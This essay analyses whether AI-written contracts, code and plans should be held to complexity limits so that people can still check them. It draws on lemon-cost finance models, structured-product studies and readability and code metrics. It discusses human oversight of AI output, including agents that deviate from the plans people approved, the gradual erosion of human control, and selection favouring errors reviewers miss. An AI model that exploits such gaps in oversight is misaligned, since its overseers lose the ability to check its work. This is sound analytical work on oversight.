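# Requiring AI-Written Contracts, Code and Plans to Stay Checkable by Humans

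## What a limit on the complexity of AI output would require

AI systems now write contracts, software and plans that other people sign, run or approve. They write faster than anyone can read, and an extra page costs almost nothing to produce. One possible response is a limit on complexity, set by a government or by the organisation using the AI, that keeps the output simple enough for people to check. Lawmakers and engineers have tried comparable limits on financial products, consumer contracts and human-written code. Whether a limit makes sense for AI depends on what "check" means, who must do it, and how much useful work the limit would rule out.

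### A lease, a code change and a plan

Suppose a bakery leases an oven. The leasing company's AI system drafts a 48-page contract, with the monthly price on page 2. A definition on page 31 renews the lease for three years unless the customer gives notice within a ten-day window, and a schedule at the back sets when that window opens. The owner reads the first few pages and signs, and she learns about the renewal only when she tries to end the lease.

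A clinic that runs its own appointment software asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step software tasks by itself, to speed up the search page. The agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that goes to a reviewer before it joins the main program. The request changes 3,000 lines in 70 files and removes a check that kept receptionists at one site from opening patient records at another. The automatic tests all pass because none of them covers that check. The clinic's only developer approves the change to code that patients depend on but will never see.

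A charity wants to move its donor records to a new supplier, and an agent draws up a plan of 140 steps for the office manager to approve. Step 96 deletes the old database, but the plan doesn't confirm that the new copy is complete until step 112. Each step makes sense when the manager reads it alone, but in this order the charity would lose its donor records if the copy failed.

These cases are invented, but they draw on documented risks and changes in work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silent file deletion and the exposure of private data among the known risks of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, an AI company that has rebuilt much of its work around its own model Claude, process more contracts and produce more code per person than before.

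The lease, the pull request and the plan are all artifacts, meaning finished pieces of work that an AI system hands over for use. An artifact's producer is the person, firm or AI system that makes it. A relying party is a person or organisation that the artifact binds, or that must act on it, without having made it. The bakery owner, the clinic's developer and patients, and the charity's manager are all relying parties. The producer gains from the relying party's mistake in the bakery's case, but nobody gains in the other two.

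### What "human-auditable" means

An artifact is human-auditable if a competent reader, with stated time and tools, can find the errors and hidden terms that matter. This can be tested only once someone specifies the kind of reader, the hours and tools allowed, and the share of problems the reader has to find. A tester can then plant known errors in a sample of artifacts, give them to readers of that kind, and count how many of the errors they find.

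If 40 small-business owners each get one hour to review an oven lease into which a lawyer has written five harmful terms, they have 200 chances in total to catch one. If they catch 90, the detection rate is 45%, and the lease falls well short of a standard set at 80%. A reader who catches each error independently with probability *p* has a probability of *p* to the power *k* of catching all *k* errors. Even at the 80% standard, a reader would have only about a one in three chance of catching all five. A longer artifact makes this worse because it has room for more errors and leaves less time for each page.

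The tester also has to count false alarms, because a reader who flags every clause would catch every error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the plausible-looking ones a model makes, so readers probably score higher on planted errors than they would on a model's own.

The answer depends on the reader. A commercial lawyer with a free day might find everything in those 48 pages. In software, the reader is often a team. Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that no single developer has ever needed to understand a whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely.

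Whether the test should allow tools is the hardest detail to settle. The bakery owner could paste the lease into an AI assistant, ask how she gets out of it, and have the answer in seconds. If the test allows this, it measures the owner and the assistant together, and almost any document might pass. Forbidding it would mean testing a kind of reader who is becoming rare. People who mainly want the owner not to lose money will accept the assistant, but those who worry about human dependence on AI will reject it, or at least require a separate test of what it misses.

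Plans bring a further difficulty because the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's later actions would match its plan. They also argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing output alone and need to supervise agents while they run. On that view, auditability is necessary but not sufficient for safe reliance.

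Auditability differs from explaining a model's internals and from labeling content as AI-made, though people often discuss the three together. An explanation of a model's internals describes the computation that led to an output. A model that researchers understand thoroughly could still write a lease that no baker can follow, and anyone could check a one-page lease even if nobody understood the model that wrote it. The owner would learn from a label who drafted page 31, but nothing about what is on it.

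### Three forms of rule, two kinds of rule-maker

Planted-error tests take too much effort to run on every artifact, so a practical rule needs an easier check or has to put the burden on somebody.

A complexity ceiling forbids any contract, code or plan whose measured complexity exceeds a fixed level. A regulator might cap small-business leases at ten pages, or a clinic might refuse pull requests of more than 400 lines. A program can enforce a ceiling by counting, but counting is crude. A 400-line cap blocks a harmless 600-line renaming and allows a ten-line change that removes an access check.

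Under an access test, a complex artifact is allowed only for readers who have shown they can understand it. The leasing company could offer its 48-page contract to a hotel chain with a legal department but would need something simpler for the bakery. The charity could go ahead with its plan once a database administrator, rather than the office manager, had approved it. This sacrifices very little when qualified readers are easy to find, but when they are scarce, the test either becomes a ban in practice or leads people to sign off on things without reading them.

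A comprehension duty makes the producer responsible for whether readers understand, without setting a numerical limit on complexity. The leasing company could write at any length, but it would be held responsible if most of its customers did not know that the lease renews automatically. This form of limit addresses the harm most directly. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody must measure understanding and the producer cannot know beforehand exactly what will satisfy the duty.

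Either a regulator or a deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to work, can adopt any of the three. The clinic could cap its pull requests now, and it has a reason to, because it suffers if the change is bad. The leasing company, also a deployer, has no such reason, because the confusion earns it three more years of payments. So self-imposed limits look plausible for code and plans that stay inside one organisation, while contracts with outsiders probably need a regulator. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, already require human oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues observe that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do and leave open whether they realistically can.

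### The case for a limit

The case for a limit starts with how much work AI can now do. In March, Cotra reported an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November, the best models were finishing tasks of about a work week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Claude writes more than 80% of the new code that Anthropic merges, according to Ghosh (2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). But the work still needs checking, because when the research group Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's tasks, none met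 its standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Human reading has not kept up with AI output. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the reading time for a week's output by department, with 26 hours in legal, policy and trust and 424 in engineering and research. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 26 hours is about 390,000 words. Much of that text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and a person looking for a bad clause reads far more slowly.

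Meanwhile, there is pressure to read less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for human input account for 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's Claude sessions, and a firm that wants more output will first try to shorten that wait. Even without that pressure, users seem to scrutinize a polished document slightly less than a conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with Claude from a single week. When Claude produced an artifact, users gave more detailed instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. These gaps are small, and users may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague outside the chat.

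The argument for a limit is that people are coming to depend on AI output they have not checked and could not check, and that a limit would make checking possible again while some people still have the skill to do it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, which is a reason to act soon.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a longer-run worry about institutions. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and buying, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI removes that need for people, which also weakens their ability to steer. If AI systems come to draft and interpret most law, for example, the rules may evolve to suit machines, until citizens need an AI's help to follow them. This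 could happen without any single system misbehaving. The paper's proposed remedies include requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that humans can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own.

This is a forecast, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out a weakness in it. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the slide worse and hardly any that slows it, but people faced with disruptive technology have often organised, resisted and changed its course. The objection is a reason to doubt that the slide is likely by default. It weakens the case for a limit less, since people who organise to resist might demand one.

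There is small-scale evidence that building quickly with AI can leave a team unable to understand its own product. Storey describes a student team that built a product quickly with generative AI and stalled in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking other parts. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why the system was designed as it was. This is one anecdote from one course, and it complicates the case for a complexity limit, because Storey's point is that a team can lose its understanding of code even when the code is tidy. The resulting advice is to treat understanding as something the team must deliver alongside the code, which is closer to a duty to comprehend the code than to a cap on its length.

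### The case against

Some work has to be complicated because its subject is. Payroll software has to follow the tax rules of every place where staff live, and a version short enough for one person to read in an afternoon would pay people the wrong amount. A strict limit would lose much of the value of capable AI, both for those who produce the output and for those who rely on it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that restraints on AI's influence often sacrifice value, and that countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't. They expect such restraints to serve mostly as stopgaps.

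They add that the more value a restraint sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Under a complexity ceiling, the leasing company could move the renewal clause to a web page that the lease mentions in passing. The coding agent could split its 3,000 lines into ten pull requests of 300, each of which looks harmless. The 140-step plan could shrink to one step, "run the migration script", with the other 139 moved into the script. Each change would satisfy the ceiling while making the output harder for a reader to check.

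The remaining objection is that readability is the wrong target. Passengers can rely on a lift without studying its control software because inspectors test it and the owner is liable if it falls. By the same reasoning, a regulator could ban automatic three-year renewals, fine clinics that expose patient records, and require a tested backup before any deletion. The backup rule would have saved the charity without anyone reading 140 steps and without restricting how the agent planned.

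This seems right, and cheaper than any limit on complexity, for harms that a regulator can name in advance. It works less well for harms that nobody has listed. The three-year renewal is an old trick, and an AI system drafting for the leasing company may come up with a new one. Penalties after the fact depend on someone noticing the damage, and the clinic's patients may never find out who opened their records. Even when the loss is obvious, a court has to trace it to a clause, so someone must still be able to read the lease.

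## How complexity favours the producer over the reader

The leasing company profits because the bakery's owner doesn't know what is on page 31 of the lease. Economists have a standard way to price that kind of ignorance, starting with the example of used cars.

### Lemons and what they cost

In an example from the magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but one car in five is a lemon, which looks fine and is worth nothing. Only the seller knows which cars are lemons, so a buyer will pay at most $800, the average value. Owners of working cars who want close to $1,000 keep them. As these owners leave the market, lemons make up more of the cars on offer and the price worth paying falls, until nobody buys at all. The economist George Akerlof described this collapse in 1970.

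The owner of a good car will still sell if she needs cash more than a car. Suppose she is moving away and would accept $800. The sale goes through, and the $200 gap between her valuation and the buyer's is the lemon cost, the value lost because a buyer can't tell bad goods from good ones. She bears this cost, while the owner of a lemon gets $800 for scrap.

Sellers can reduce the lemon cost by offering a warranty or showing repair records. Banks can also reduce it by pooling assets. Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank knows the default rate, but buyers know only that it lies between 10% and 15%, so to them the pool could be worth anything from $85 million to $90 million. Instead of selling the whole pool, the bank can sell a claim on the first $80 million that the mortgages pay and keep the rest. If defaults are independent,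 the average payout on that claim stays within 1% of $80 million at either rate, so the buyer hardly needs to know the actual rate. This arrangement, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), can bring the lemon cost close to zero for a seller with a single pool.

### A trap spread over many simple products

A large bank sells thousands of these claims, so it also decides which loans go into which pool. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) show in the full version of their paper how a seller can exploit that choice.

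In their model, loans come in classes, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in a good class default half the time, and loans in a lemon class always default. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes to expect, but only the seller knows which classes are lemons. The seller sorts all the loans into pools and sells one product per pool. Each product pays a fixed sum unless too many loans in its pool default.

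In an invented example, a seller has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each, and 50 of the classes are lemons. The seller makes 1,000 pools of 100 loans, with no two loans in a pool from the same class, and sells a product based on each pool. A product fails if more than 65 of its loans default. A pool without lemons averages 50 defaults and exceeds 65 about once in a thousand times. If the seller spreads the 5,000 lemon loans evenly, each pool gets five, and about 4 of the 1,000 products fail. If the seller instead puts 25 lemon loans into each of 200 pools, about a quarter of those 200 products fail, which brings the total to about 50. The loans are the same in both cases, but in the second the seller keeps the money that the extra failed products would have paid out.

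Arora and colleagues call the overloaded pools a booby trap. The overload can be small because the number of defaults in a pool of *D* good loans normally varies by only about half the square root of *D*. A surplus of roughly that many bad loans is enough to push a product towards its limit.

Buyers can see what is in every pool, but they don't know which classes are bad. The direct way to look for a trap is to check, for every possible set of 50 classes, whether some group of products holds too many loans from it. With 1,000 classes, there are about 10<sup>85</sup> such sets.

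A faster method would have to work from the overall pattern, which can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each class and each product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. If the seller sorted the loans at random, the lines are scattered at random too. A booby trap is a group of classes and a group of products with more lines between them than chance would produce. Detecting it is equivalent to the hidden dense subgraph problem, which computer scientists believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time when the graph is large and the extra lines are few. The trap in the invented case is crude enough that a standard statistical test would expose it.

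Factoring is a more familiar example of a puzzle that is easier to make than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but a person who starts with 39,888,977 has to search for the two factors. A computer finds them at once, but the search becomes impossibly long as the numbers grow. Arora and colleagues use this to design an absurd security whose contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying can estimate what the contract is worth, but even Goldman Sachs would have no idea. The number fits in a paragraph, so a cap on page length wouldn't protect the buyer.

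### What the trap costs, and who pays

For a whole portfolio, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as the difference between the expected payout with no lemon classes and the expected payout with the largest possible number, 2*n*, arranged as harmfully as the seller can manage. A buyer with unlimited computing power would detect any trap and refuse to buy, and so faces only randomly sorted lemons, but a real buyer can't rule a trap out. The table gives their results for *N* classes, *M* products and *D* loans per pool, ignoring constant factors. The values in brackets use *N* = 10,000, *M* = 2,500 and *D* = 400.

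| What the bank sells | Lemon cost, unlimited buyer | Lemon cost, real buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | *n* | *n* |
| Products that pay all or nothing | *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*) (0.2*n*) | *n* · √(*N*/*M*) (2*n*) |
| Products whose payout shrinks gradually | *n* · *N*/(*MD*) (0.01*n*) | *n* · √(*N*/(*MD*)) (0.1*n*) |
| An all-or-nothing product built from all-or-nothing products | close to 0 | about *N*/4 |

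For all-or-nothing products, real buyers do worse than if they had bought the loans directly. Products whose payout shrinks gradually are more common. For these, the trap removes part of the benefit of pooling, but buyers still do better than with plain loans. The gap becomes extreme with stacked products, where a buyer with unlimited computing power loses almost nothing but a real buyer can lose a large part of the portfolio's value.

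The seller gains only while buyers don't realise that they can't detect a trap. Buyers who know this will assume there is one and pay less, so honest sellers lose too. Arora and colleagues work through the example of a seller who values a dollar of assets at 90 cents in cash and whose portfolio is 10% lemons. Selling the loans directly costs this seller 6.23% of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, and selling a single CDO costs about 1%. With many products, and assuming plausible ranges for their payouts, the loss is 2.34% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.54% if they don't. Selling nothing would cost 9%.

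An honest seller has no obvious way to prove that a product hasn't been tampered with, because computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a graph contains no dense part. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after they have lost their money. The companion commentary, *Technical Perspective*, says that sellers could fool buyers and make excess profits, or buyers could learn not to trust any seller. A different design might avoid both outcomes, and David Zuckerman later worked out a tamper-resistant one.

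Each product in this example is simple enough to describe in one sentence. It pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its 100 loans default. A regulator who capped the complexity of each product would approve all 1,000, and the trap would remain, because it lies in how the loans are spread across the products. Disclosure wouldn't help either, since every buyer in the model can already see every pool.

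Contracts can work the same way without any mathematics. Suppose the bakery signs three one-page agreements. The lease ends only when all related agreements have ended, the service plan renews every year, and the payment form treats each monthly payment as consent to the next renewal. The owner could understand each page and still not notice that she can never leave. All three agreements would pass a limit applied to each document separately.

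### How solid the hardness assumption is

The result depends on an unproved assumption about two ways of generating the graph. In the honest version, each product links to *D* random classes. In the rigged version, the seller first picks 2*n* classes and *m* products at random, then places *d* of each chosen product's links inside the chosen classes. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart with any fixed advantage over guessing. It applies when *N* is far below *MD*, *n* and *m* grow faster than the square roots of *N* and *M*, *d* is around the square root of *D*, and, to keep the overload small enough to hide, (*md*²/*n*)² stays far below *MD*²/*N*.

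This is a more specialized claim than the conjecture that P differs from NP, and *Technical Perspective* acknowledges that it could be false. Researchers still treat the problem as hard. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses a heuristic for what fast algorithms can do to derive lower bounds on the time needed to find a planted dense part. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites a dozen papers that use reductions to show that a fast method for this or a similar problem would also solve planted clique, another problem that researchers conjecture to be hard.

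Such beliefs are less reliable than they were a year ago. In October, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, this has no practical effect yet because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10<sup>10000</sup> variables. Other beliefs have held up. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that AI proved a limit on quantum speedups that he and a colleague had conjectured in 2009.

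Even the arithmetic example needs a caveat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Tangermann (2026) points out in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA, the best-known system built on factoring. Likewise, if someone finds a faster way to detect dense subgraphs, the lemon cost falls accordingly, at least for buyers who have the method.

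For most AI output, this uncertainty matters less than whether the work is hard only for people or for machines too. An AI assistant can find the renewal clause in the bakery's lease in seconds, but if the assumption holds, no assistant can find a well-hidden booby trap. Ordinary leases and pull requests are probably hard only for people, so the finance result is a worst case for them, and a reader with good tools should do much better.

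### What happened when banks sold complex products to households

Arora and colleagues warn that the effect they describe would be difficult to find in historical data, because losses from a well-made trap look like bad luck. Researchers have instead studied whether banks earn more from products that are harder to understand.

One large study covers European retail structured products, investments sold to households with payouts set by a fixed formula and tied to, for example, a share index. One such product, Jayanne 4, collected more than €2 billion for the French bank Crédit Agricole in 2007. Its payout depended on the worst-performing of four share indices in some years and on an average of six-monthly readings of all four at the end. It earned investors about 1.8% a year over eight years.

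Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, ran a text-analysis program over standardized English descriptions of about 55,000 such products from 2002 to 2010. After they dropped unusable records, 53,541 remained, worth about €1.45 trillion. They counted complexity in three ways:

- the number of features in the payout formula, such as a cap or a clause that ends the product early
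- the number of scenarios, which the program found by searching for words like "if" and "otherwise"
- the length of the description in characters

The investment product Unigarant returned the investor's capital plus half of any rise in an index. It scored one feature, one scenario and 226 characters. Fixeo could end after 18 months, and it passed the index's full loss on to the investor if the index fell below 60% of its starting level. It scored three features, four scenarios and 636 characters. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period.

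More complex products had higher headline rates, meaning the advertised yearly return in the best case. Each extra feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the type of product, the seller, the country and the year. Text length had no clear link to the headline rate after the same adjustments. On all three measures of complexity, more complex products were also more likely to expose the buyer to a total loss.

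More complex products also seem to have earned the banks more. Célérier and Vallée estimated that the hidden markup, the gap between a product's price and what it cost the bank to hedge, rose by 0.34 percentage points a year with each extra feature. That estimate rests on only 141 products, all tied to one share index. In a separate check of 5,282 products with known outcomes, each extra feature went with a yearly return 0.40 percentage points lower.

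These correlations can't show that complexity caused the losses or the profits. A bank that wants to advertise 8% when safe investments pay under 4% has to attach conditions, so the complexity may result from the high rate. The published version of the study, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017), concludes that complexity is a by-product of banks catering to people who want high yields. Some buyers may also have wanted the particular mix of risks that a complicated formula provides. Célérier and Vallée argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because complexity and the gap between headline and market rates both rose when interest rates were low, and because complex products were more profitable.

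The evidence about who bought the more complex products is mixed. Savings banks, which serve mainly rural and low- to middle-income households, sold products with more features than commercial banks did. Private banks, whose clients are wealthy, did too, by nearly as large a margin. This fits poorly with the idea that banks simply aim their most confusing products at the people least able to read them.

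*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) comes closer to identifying a cause, using data on 28,000 investment products sold in the United States. In one pair, the same bank issued two products on the same day, tied to the same share. The simpler one paid 9.5% and protected the investor unless the share ended more than 20% down. The other advertised an 18% return and protection against falls of up to 35%, but the investor lost that protection if the share was down more than 35% on any day before the end. Across the market, extra conditions like this raised advertised returns by an average of 11 percentage points without raising the returns investors received.

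To test whether advertised rates drive demand, Vokata used the fact that banks often fix these rates before the sales period begins. Changes in a bank's costs before the rate was fixed altered both the rate and demand, while similar changes afterwards altered neither. So buyers respond to the advertised rate, and the bank funds it through conditions in the fine print. Vokata puts the cost to investors at $1.6 billion over ten years. However, the harmful condition in the paired example is only about a sentence long, so a cap on length would do little to prevent it.

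Brazilian data suggest that some readers cope well with complexity. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) studied 43,223 investment products issued and matured between 2016 and 2019, using records of who bought each one. Complex products returned 1.7 percentage points a year less than simple ones after adjustment for issuer, underlying asset and timing. The shortfall was concentrated among people who had never invested in shares or derivatives. People with that experience earned about 0.5 points a year more than the others on simple products and about 1.6 points more on complex ones.

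Experienced investors' advantage came partly from buying more often through independent brokers, who have a reputation to protect and screen what they sell. It may not come from reading the formulas better. The poor returns on complex products were concentrated in those that banks sold directly. Nobody assigned investors to products at random, so experienced buyers may also differ in ways the data don't record. With experience held constant, wealthier and better-educated investors did worse on complex products, so an access test based on wealth or degrees would have let in many of the wrong people. This evidence favours an access test over a ban, but only if the test measures relevant experience. It gives little support to the approach of Belgium's regulator, which in 2011 asked firms to stop selling the most complex products to individuals.

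### When nobody means to deceive

In the finance model, the seller knows where the bad loans are, decides where to put them, and profits when buyers miss them. The agent that rewrote the clinic's search page may not have known that it was removing an important check, and it gained nothing when the developer missed the change. This difference matters because bad loans do little damage when the seller sorts them at random. In the invented case above, random sorting would cause only about 4 or 5 failures, compared with 50 with the trap.

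Errors in code often don't average out the way loan defaults do. A pool of loans can absorb more than a dozen extra defaults before the product built on it fails, whereas one missing check in code can expose every patient record behind it. Even if nobody planted the errors deliberately, the developer still has to find a small number of serious ones in work that took far less effort to produce than to check.

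Mathematics offers a clear example of work that is unreadable without being deceitful. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Several independent checks have confirmed the proof, so its length doesn't weaken confidence in the result, but the bakery owner has no comparable program to check whether a lease is fair.

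Selection can also produce a trap that nobody planned. Suppose a leasing company has its AI system draft 50 versions of a lease, tries each on some customers and keeps the one that earns the most. A version with a renewal clause on page 31 might win because customers miss the clause, even if nobody at the company realises this. Code review could have a similar effect. If reviewers reject the bad changes they spot, and developers tune the coding agent on what gets approved, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In both cases somebody gains, at least for a while, from output that readers can't check, even if nobody is dishonest.

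The market collapse applies here only in part. The owner of a sound car withholds it when the price is too low, and a careful human contractor might do the same with good work, but a coding agent doesn't. If the clinic can't distinguish a change that someone tested for two days from one that nobody tested, it will pay the same for both, and the careful contractor will find other customers or stop testing. Firms that sell AI tools face the same pressure. After one bad experience, a clinic may start rejecting all AI-written changes, including the good ones. An honest supplier therefore has its own reason to support a limit on complexity, provided that the limit helps customers tell its work from a careless rival's.

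## How complexity is measured

A complexity ceiling needs a number that a program can compute in seconds. That number is useful only if the artifacts that exceed the limit are the artifacts where readers miss things. Researchers have tested this for contract language and code, with mostly discouraging results. There is no accepted complexity measure for plans.

### Readability formulas

The best-known measure for prose is the reading-ease score that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948. It combines sentence length with word length:

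score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts Part 3* uses a readability score that is higher for easier text, with 30 as the mark for difficult text and 60 for plain English.

Suppose the renewal clause in the bakery's lease reads: "This lease shall renew for successive periods of three years unless the customer delivers written notice of termination to the company within the notice window specified in Schedule 4." The clause is one sentence of 29 words and 52 syllables, so its score is 206.8 − 29.4 − 151.7, or about 26.

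The leasing company could write instead: "This lease renews for three years at a time. To stop it, write to us in the notice window. Schedule 4 sets the window." This version has three sentences, 24 words and 29 syllables, and scores about 96.

The second version is much better prose, but the owner still has to find Schedule 4 to learn when the window opens. Neither score would change if "three years" became "nine years" or if the words within each sentence were shuffled.

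The score also depends on the software, because programs differ in how they split words into syllables. *Assessing Plain and Intelligible Language in the Consumer Rights Act* describes a test of one travel-insurance contract on six calculators. Their results on the Gunning FOG index, a popular formula, ranged from 16.5 to 21.1 years of education needed to read the contract. Arbel (2024), in *The Readability of Contracts*, found gaps of up to 4.6 years on identical text. Across 2 million contracts, Arbel also found that the median consumer agreement scores almost the same as a daily news article, so a limit that most consumer contracts failed would fail many newspapers too. A rule can name one formula and one calculator, as some US state laws do, but that only makes the score consistent.

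*Assessing Plain and Intelligible Language in the Consumer Rights Act* tests whether a contract's reading score tracks how well people understand it. The researchers gave consumers the exclusions from seven travel-insurance policies, along with 28 short stories about holidays that went wrong, and asked whether the policy would pay. In one story, civil unrest and bomb threats closed a resort in Kenya shortly before the customer was due to fly. The consumers generally did badly, and a contract's reading score did not correlate significantly with the share of correct answers.

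This is weaker evidence against the formulas than it sounds. Even the easiest of the seven contracts required nearly 14 years of education, so the study had no simple contract for comparison. With only seven contracts, a correlation must also exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

Rewriting a contract does seem to help people understand it. In a 1977 experiment by Jeffrey Davis, people who read a redrafted consumer-credit contract scored 26% better on a comprehension test than people who read the original. The gain required both cutting unnecessary clauses and improving the wording. In 1994, Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron found that simpler words and sentences improved comprehension of contracts, although comprehension stayed low, and that defining the legal terms made no significant difference. So a regulator has good reason to want plain drafting, but weak grounds for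 treating a score of 60 as proof of it.

### Counting the paths through code

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed limiting programs by the number of independent paths through them. To count the paths, a tool draws the program as a graph, with a node for each block of code and an edge wherever the program can move from one block to another. The cyclomatic complexity is then

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*

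where *e* is the number of edges, *n* the number of nodes and *p* the number of separate components, which is 1 for a single function.

The clinic's access check might look like this:

```
def can_open(user, record):
    if user.site != record.site:
        return False
    if record.locked:
        return False
    return True
```

The function refuses access if the user works at another site or if someone has locked the record. Its graph has six nodes: two tests, three return statements and an exit. Two edges leave each test and one edge leads from each return statement to the exit, for a total of seven. The complexity is therefore 7 − 6 + 2 × 1 = 3. For code like this, a programmer can get the same answer by counting the yes-or-no decisions and adding one.

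The customary limit is 10, which McCabe called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers who went over it had to split or redo the function. McCabe made an exception for a long list of independent cases, where each case adds to the score but a reader can take them one at a time. A software-testing guide from NIST, the US standards agency, goes further and lets developers exceed the limit if they explain why in writing.

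The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. The measure adds a point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or an "if", and extra points when one sits inside another. A list of cases counts once, however long it is. The access check scores 2. Moving the test for locked records inside the test for the site would raise the score to 3 without changing what the function does.

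The table compares these versions with one in which the coding agent has removed the site check. The last column counts the things a reader must look up elsewhere, such as what makes a record "locked".

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Items to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Same logic, nested | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Site check removed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The version that exposes patient records scores best in every column. Complexity measures can't detect what is missing, so a complexity ceiling can at most leave the clinic's developer enough time to notice the gap.

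### How well code measures predict understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether 121 metrics of code, its documentation and developers' experience correlated with how well people understood the code. They asked 63 students and professional developers to read Java methods and answer questions about them. None of the metrics correlated significantly with understanding, according to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020). When other researchers reanalysed the data, they found that combinations of code features had a small but significant correlation with understanding.

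Cognitive complexity does somewhat better. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten earlier experiments, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations. Code with higher cognitive complexity took people longer to understand, with an average correlation of 0.54. The correlation with the number of questions they answered correctly was only −0.13, and it ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 across the individual experiments.

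One explanation is that people slow down on difficult code until they get it right. If so, the measure may matter more than these figures suggest for a reviewer with ten minutes, who can't take longer on difficult code. But the code in these experiments was simple, with a median cognitive complexity between 1 and 7.5 in each, so the results are weak evidence about a change to 70 files.

The obvious alternative to both measures is program length. McCabe rejected it because a 50-line program with 25 consecutive "if" statements can have 33.5 million distinct paths through it. NIST gives examples of a 282-line function with a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a 30-line function with a complexity of 28.

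In ordinary code, however, size and cyclomatic complexity often rise together. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-established library, so consistently that the two measures were almost interchangeable. But *The cross cyclomatic complexity* (2020) cites a study of Java methods that found no strong linear correlation. Size also accounts for much of what other metrics seem to predict. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of a well-known set of code metrics no longer correlated with faults once researchers controlled for size. A cap on lines may therefore work nearly as well as a more elaborate limit, and everyone can understand it.

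The measures may overlook what matters most in AI-written code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had four AI models carry out follow-up tasks on either human-written code or the model's own version of it. Building on the model's version usually lowered the success rate, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

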